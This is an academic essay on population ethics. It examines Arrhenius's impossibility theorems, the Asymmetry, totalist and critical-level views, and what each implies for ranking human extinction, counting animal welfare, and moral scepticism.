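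If we give up the fifth condition, one person at −10 and a billion at +100 can again rank below one person at −9 and a billion at +1. If the difference between −9 and −10 is an extra minute of pain, most people would find this verdict very hard to accept. But the condition looks worse the more often one applies it. In the thesis, Arrhenius acknowledges an implication that theorists with a "negativist inclination" might find bothersome: for any number of terrible lives, there is some number of people whose rise from drab to excellent lives would compensate for them. Knutsson finds this extremely implausible. If betterness is transitive and enough extra minutes add up to a lifetime of agony, anyone who accepts every extra minute has to accept the lifetime. Neither author's arguments settle whether our judgement about the single minute or our judgement about the lifetime is the better guide.

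Arrhenius proposes a compromise that gives negative welfare more weight than positive welfare. If suffering counts tenfold, a new life at −10 cancels a new life at +100. The reason to avoid creating miserable people is then much stronger than the reason to create happy ones, and Dominance holds. This keeps what Arrhenius takes to be the main intuition behind the Asymmetry, but drops the claim that happy lives give us no reason to create them. The theorem still applies, because weighted totalism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A million people at −100 count for minus one billion, and slightly more than a billion people at +1 outweigh them.

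### Reasons instead of goodness

The Asymmetry began as a claim about what we have reason to do, which Narveson summed up by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A defender could say that Arrhenius has refuted a restatement of this claim rather than the claim itself. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) develops the most detailed defence of this kind. Frick argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Similarly, we have reason to keep a promise we have made, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. This would explain Narveson's contrast between a childless couple and a couple who knowingly have a miserable child.

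Frick keeps the notion of goodness but reverses the order of explanation. On his view, one outcome is better than another because of the reasons we would have, under certain conditions, to bring it about. The comparison between two outcomes can therefore depend on which other options are available. Frick uses this to challenge the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and to solve the Mere Addition Paradox.

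In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley argues against all views on which we may create happy people but need not do so. For example, those that permit creating the worse off of two possible people must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts when further options are added. Frick tries to avoid permitting that choice by adding a separate requirement on how we select among the people we could create.

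In chapter 11 of the thesis, and again in *The Paradoxes Of Future Generations And Normative Theory* (2004), Arrhenius asked whether the paradoxes vanish when one asks only what to do. The thesis first considers people who give up the transitivity of "better than". Suppose an act is right only if its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's. If the outcomes form a circle in which each is worse than some other, every available act is wrong. The circles in the theorems contain only one strict "better than", so this argument might not rule out every option, but Arrhenius thinks the conditions lose little of their appeal if the other comparisons are made strict too. Some would accept that such choices are moral dilemmas. Arrhenius replies, following Österberg, that it must at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly.

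Judgments about what one ought to do have no obvious counterpart to transitivity. Parfit imagined a woman who can either have a child with a moderate disability or have no child, where both choices are permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with the disability. Permissibility depends on the available alternatives, so verdicts from separate choices cannot be combined to form a cycle.

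Arrhenius therefore puts all the options into a single choice and rewrites most of the conditions in the form "if choosing A is wrong, choosing B is wrong too". The proof of the thesis's sixth theorem, with illustrative numbers, is as follows.

1. Creating 10,110 people at level 2 is wrong, because one could create 10,110 people at level 3.
2. If that is wrong, so is creating 110 people with excellent lives and 10,000 at level 1, which is far less equal.
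3. If it is wrong to add those 10,000 people to the 110, it is wrong to add one person slightly below neutral instead.
4. If that is wrong, so is creating 10 people with excellent lives and 101 at level 3, since this avoids one slightly bad life at the cost of a hundred excellent ones.
5. If it is wrong to add those 10 excellent lives to the 101, it is wrong to add 10,009 more people at level 3. But that is the option that made the first one wrong.

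All five options are now wrong. Some of these conditions are stronger than the 2011 ones, but Arrhenius says one can convert the other theorems in the same way.

The result does apply to Frick's view. Letting comparisons vary with the alternatives doesn't help when the alternatives stay fixed throughout, so Frick has to reject one of the conditions or accept a dilemma. The natural place to resist the argument is step 4. If the hundred people with excellent lives would not otherwise exist, their happiness is no reason to create them, while the life below neutral is a strong reason against the option that contains it. A defender can then hold that creating the slightly bad life is wrong and that creating the 10 excellent lives and 101 drab ones is not. This is close to Knutsson's position but narrower, because it allows gains to people who already exist to outweigh someone's misery. But the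 defender must say the same however many excellent lives are at stake, even though every option creates large numbers of people and the one bad life is only just below neutral.

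## What the theorems imply about human extinction

If humanity dies out, a very large number of people who could have lived never will. The 2011 theorem does not settle whether that would be a loss, because none of its five conditions compares adding happy people with adding nobody. Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism compare populations of the same size, while Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition compare one group of new people with another.

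Two of the conditions together come close. As in the first step of the proof, adding a hundred excellent lives and five miserable ones to any population is at least as good as adding 105 drab lives. By Weak Non-Sadism, adding the 105 drab lives is at least as good as adding only the five miserable ones. So if the five miserable people exist anyway, adding the hundred excellent lives is at least as good as adding nobody.

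That is still consistent with the hundred lives making no difference. Anyone who accepts both conditions and the Asymmetry Principle must say they make none, whether the hundred people are at 50 or at 60, and so must also say that making them happier would not improve the world. Defenders of the Asymmetry therefore have reason to give up one of the two conditions. The theorem does not establish which one, so its only bearing on extinction is to show what someone must accept or reject to hold each view.

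### One future, six rankings

Suppose the future will contain either nobody, or 10 billion people with welfare +50 and 1 million with welfare −50, and that people who already exist fare equally well either way. The table gives the value of the populated future relative to extinction, first for this case and then for one with 5 billion people at −50 instead of 1 million.

| View | 1 million at −50 | 5 billion at −50 | Condition given up |
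|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | +499.95 billion | +250 billion | Weak Quality Addition |
| Totalism, suffering counted tenfold | +499.5 billion | −2,000 billion | Weak Quality Addition |
| Critical level of 10 | +399.94 billion | +100 billion | Weak Non-Sadism |
| Critical range from 0 to 100 | Incomparable | Incomparable | Weak Non-Sadism, Weak Quality Addition |
| Happy lives count for zero | −50 million | −250 billion | General Non-Extreme Priority, Egalitarian Dominance |
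| Misery first, happiness as a tie-break | Worse | Worse | General Non-Extreme Priority |

Knowing which condition a view violates is little help in predicting how it ranks extinction. Totalism and its tenfold version violate the same condition, but they differ on whether extinction is better than the second future. A view would rank extinction above the first future only if it counted suffering more than 10,000 times as heavily as happiness.

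On the critical-range rule, the first future is worth 499.95 billion if c is 0 and −500.15 billion if c is 100, so it is incomparable with extinction. A range from 0 to 40 would rank the future above extinction. With the range from 0 to 100, extinction is better only if more than 10 billion people are at −50. With fewer, the happy lives keep the total positive when c is 0, so the two outcomes are incomparable even if 5 billion people live in misery.

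### Does the Asymmetry make extinction desirable?

Several philosophers have thought that the asymmetry favours extinction. In 2004 Nils Holtug imagined the last inhabitants of the earth deciding whether to have children. Among billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating the descendants, but the happiness of the rest does not count in favour, so it would be better to let humanity end. Thomas gives a smaller example in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. One act creates Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad. Abel has a complaint about this act, but nobody has one about the alternative.

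Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that Holtug's argument also needs the premise that a bad thing and a neutral thing add up to something bad. This is true if happy lives have a value of exactly zero, but false if adding a happy life produces an outcome incomparable with the original, and defenders of the Asymmetry have independent reason to say that it does.

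Mogensen supports the reply with a case adapted from Tomi Francis. In one outcome, Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. In another, Beom-seok and Csaba also exist, both at 1. Changing Beom-seok's level to −1 and Csaba's to 5 seems to improve the second outcome, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. By the Asymmetry, Afryea living alone is not better than the outcome with the other two at 1. Since betterness is transitive, it is also not better than the outcome with them at −1 and 5, which adds only one bad life and one good one.

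The argument also applies to the future with 10 billion happy people and 1 million miserable ones. If that future is better than a second one in which the same people all have a welfare of +1, and extinction is not better than the second, then extinction is not better than the first.

The reply depends on letting large gains to happy people outweigh other people's fall into misery, which is the kind of trade that General Non-Extreme Priority permits. Knutsson and Wolf reject such trades, so the reply does not work for them. But the Asymmetry is compatible with such trades, and Mogensen needs only this to show that the Asymmetry does not by itself make extinction desirable.

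A problem with this reply is that happy lives that can neutralise bad things can also neutralise good ones. Suppose Afryea could live alone at welfare level 5, or live at 6 with Beom-seok at 1. It would be better than the second outcome if both lived at 5, because welfare would be equal and the total higher. But by the Asymmetry, both living at 5 is not better than Afryea living alone at 5. So 6 and 1 is not better than Afryea alone at 5 either, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living.

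This makes it hard to argue for survival on other grounds. Suppose people now alive would gain a billion units of welfare from knowing that humanity will continue. On the critical-range rule, the first future would then be worth anything from about +501 billion to −499 billion, and would still be incomparable with extinction. Adding the value of art, science or humanity itself might also leave the two incomparable.

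Frick tries to limit this effect by letting the ranking depend on which outcomes are available. Suppose Afryea could live alone at welfare level 5, live at 5 with Beom-seok at 1, or live with Beom-seok with both at 4. Frick says that the second outcome is worse than the first when all three are available, because it is unjust to Beom-seok, but not when the equal outcome is unavailable. Mogensen objects that all three might arise naturally, without anyone choosing between them. It would be strange if an outcome became worse merely because someone could choose between it and the others.

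### Gambling with future lives

In practice, policies change the probability of extinction, and every new person has some chance of a bad life. Counting possible suffering but not possible happiness then has drastic results. A child with 10,000 chances in 10,001 of a life at +50, and one chance of a life at −50, would have an expected value of about −0.005, so it would be better not to have the child unless it benefited somebody else.

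Thomas's 2019 working paper develops several complete theories of the Asymmetry that are meant to handle uncertainty plausibly. Its general principles reduce every uncertain choice to choices without uncertainty, and to choices involving only one person. Where the same people exist whatever happens, the principles are compatible with totalism. Thomas also considers "hard" versions of the Asymmetry, on which creating good lives cannot justify harming people who exist independently of the choice. On such a version, the happiness of descendants could not justify a programme that reduced the risk of extinction at those people's expense. A hard version would meet the objection that a new person's happiness can cancel somebody else's loss, but it would also remove the main reason for making large sacrifices to prevent extinction.

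Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends the Asymmetry differently, in reply to McMahan. McMahan regards human extinction as the worst of all practically possible outcomes. In one of his cases, borrowed from Jonathan Glover, a pill gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them infertile. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse because of the people who would then never live. In his view, these people matter for their own sakes even if they never exist, and a good life would benefit them.

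Roberts accepts all this but denies that it explains why extinction would be bad. The argument also needs the premise that a person's loss counts against an outcome in which that person never exists. According to Roberts, a loss counts only against outcomes that contain the person who suffers it. So a miserable child's suffering counts against creating the child, but the happiness a possible child misses by never existing does not count against any outcome. McMahan would have to refute this distinction before concluding that extinction is the worst outcome.

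McMahan also imagines settling a distant planet with many happy people and a smaller number of miserable ones. The Asymmetry seems to forbid this, which McMahan takes as a reason to reject it. Roberts replies that settling the planet is permissible because it is a good gamble for each prospective person. In the 10-billion-person future, the chance of a miserable life would be one in 10,001. But unlike Mogensen, Roberts accepts that the resulting mixed population is worse than an empty planet.

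Roberts supports the verdict by comparing the settlers to a parent who takes a favourable gamble on behalf of a child. The comparison is imperfect, because the parent's gamble may well succeed, whereas among billions of people some will almost certainly be miserable. So the settlers would almost certainly bring about what Roberts considers the worse of the two outcomes.

McMahan acknowledges that his position also faces a difficulty. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. A strong reason to create such a person would give people a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

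These disagreements might also be weak evidence about the Asymmetry. Christopher Meacham, whom Knutsson cites, argues that extinction cases bring in irrelevant intuitions. Someone who imagines extinction may be reacting to the deaths of existing people, or to the loss of everything those people were working for, and neither depends on whether happy lives are worth creating.

### Counting animals

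The table above includes only people, whereas totalism counts the welfare of every creature that has any. Mogensen points out that including animals could weaken the totalist case for human survival. Over four decades, land vertebrate numbers fell by an average of 28 per cent and marine vertebrate numbers by 22 per cent. If wild animals have lives that are just worth living, human civilisation may be replacing an enormous number of slightly good lives with a smaller number of much better ones. A totalist who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion cannot assume that this is an improvement. But if most wild animals have lives worse than neutral, the same decline counts in favour of human survival.

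Critical-level utilitarianism probably implies that the world would be better without most wild animals, even if their lives are worth living, because those lives would fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggest a lower critical level for species whose members have less unified lives, and zero for those that live only in the present. But if the level for ants is zero, a large enough population of ants with barely good lives is better than any population of flourishing humans.

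Farming raises the question of whether enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones. The United States produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and experts disagree about whether their lives are worth living. If these lives are slightly worse than neutral, ordinary totalism implies that enough of them would outweigh all human happiness. Under lexical totalism, they would not, because the superior goods in the best human lives outweigh any number of mildly bad lives. Philosophers developed lexical totalism largely to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also gives them a way to resist one argument for human extinction.

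### What shared costs can establish

Since every population axiology must give up something plausible, totalists argue that the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive objection to theirs. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes the choice between theories as one of "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors declared that an adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The economist Dean Spears made the same point in an online discussion of Thornley's paper on risky choices, adding that dropping this requirement makes a satisfactory population ethics possible. Thornley agreed that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be satisfactory.

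Critics can answer that the 2011 theorem does not require us to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and that totalists must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In a related case, totalism ranks a future with 1 million people at −50 and 51 million at +1 above extinction, because the total is +1 million. A million people in that future are miserable and nobody has a life much above neutral, so a defence of drab lives does not explain why it would be better than having no future people.

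Those who give suffering special weight also argue that rival views, like their own, conflict with plausible conditions. Some of them use the third theorem in Arrhenius's thesis, whose conditions Moberger (2024) sets out in *Impossible Ethics*. Quality Addition requires that adding some number of excellent lives be at least as good as adding any number of drab ones. Non-Extreme Priority, like the condition of the same name in the theorem of 2000, requires that enough excellent lives be able to make up for one slightly bad one. Totalists reject Quality Addition, and those who think happiness cannot compensate for suffering reject Non-Extreme Priority. Those who use the theorem argue that since both conditions are hard to deny, we should not be confident in totalism, and so we should be less confident that preventing extinction has enormous value.

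This argument is about priorities, such as whether to work on preventing extinction or reducing future suffering, and does not justify causing extinction. As Greaves notes, one can rank outcomes and still accept moral constraints on how people may bring about the better ones, and a catastrophe that killed everyone alive would wrong its victims however the resulting futures ranked.

If some differences in welfare do not divide into slight ones, lexical totalism satisfies all five of the 2011 conditions, so those five do not force a choice between the two conditions. But it violates Inequality Aversion, which is a condition of the third theorem. Inequality Aversion requires that, if some people have excellent lives and a large enough group is at a low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between. Lexical totalism denies this when lives at the level in between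 contain no superior goods, since no number of small gains makes up for losing those goods. Thornley argues that Inequality Aversion loses its plausibility if welfare has this structure, so a lexical totalist has a reason to reject it. The risky versions of the theorems still apply.

Escaping the theorem would not settle whether extinction is worse than survival either. Under lexical totalism, survival is better if the future contains 10 billion lives with superior goods and 1 million equally terrible ones. But if no life contains superior goods, a single terrible life makes the future worse than extinction, however many drab lives it also contains.

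If every view has some implausible implication, finding one is not enough to dismiss a view. Both sides can use this argument, so it favours neither. But the theorems do not show that the implications are equally implausible, and someone who finds the Very Repugnant Conclusion far worse than the loss of General Non-Extreme Priority can reasonably reject totalism for that reason.

We need a further principle to decide what to do when we are in doubt about the theories. One proposal is to weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose we are undecided between totalism and the view that happy lives count for zero, and measure value on the same scale for both. Survival in the first future then has a positive expected value if the probability of totalism is above one in 10,000. Uncertainty would strengthen the case for preventing extinction,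 because far more is at stake under totalism. But it is unclear whether different theories share a scale, and a theory that puts misery first has no rate at which happiness could compensate for it. The impossibility theorems provide neither a shared scale nor such a rate.

### From inconsistency to scepticism

In the 2011 chapter, Arrhenius raises a more general worry. The theorem shows that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. If a moral theory must be consistent to be justified, it seems that "there is no moral theory which can be justified". Later, Arrhenius adds that philosophers have examined the beliefs behind the conditions about as carefully as one could ask, so if even these are unreliable, perhaps we should distrust all our moral intuitions. Arrhenius presents this as a challenge without endorsing it.

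Moberger compares the challenge with two imaginary discoveries. If 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 turned out to be inconsistent, we would have no idea what had gone wrong and would distrust our arithmetical intuitions generally. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, by contrast, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although these beliefs cannot all be true. We remain very reliable at judging whether a ticket will lose, because we knew from the start that our reasons were not conclusive.

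Moberger argues that the conditions of population ethics are more like the beliefs about lottery tickets. They are meant to hold for all possible populations, so one of them might have a strange counterexample and still be nearly true, as Newtonian mechanics is. Some are also controversial. Totalists, for example, reject Quality Addition, and few people would lose faith in their other moral beliefs if it proved false. Moberger adds that if inconsistency between plausible claims were enough for general scepticism, that scepticism would extend well beyond ethics, since the free will debate also involves claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

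Moberger's main example is a theorem with the condition that we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but many philosophers now accept that conclusion. The reply is somewhat weaker against the 2011 theorem, because the Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to accept. But totalists accept it, and Knutsson rejects General Non-Extreme Priority, so that theorem also depends on contested claims.

McMahan concludes instead that the problems of population ethics are the greatest challenge to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Shelly Kagan has suggested that inconsistency would be easier to accept if morality were only a tool, since the best tool might be inconsistent. Moberger rejects the argument against realism for much the same reasons as the sceptical argument. Even if one of several plausible principles is false, that does not show that there are no moral truths for the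 others to describe.

On Moberger's account, we can still trust everyday judgements about particular populations, such as that Sweden is better off today than during the Black Death. But judging extinction means comparing a future of billions of happy lives and many miserable ones with a future of no lives. That comparison involves the trade-offs on which Arrhenius's conditions conflict, so we can reject general scepticism and still doubt our intuitions about extinction.
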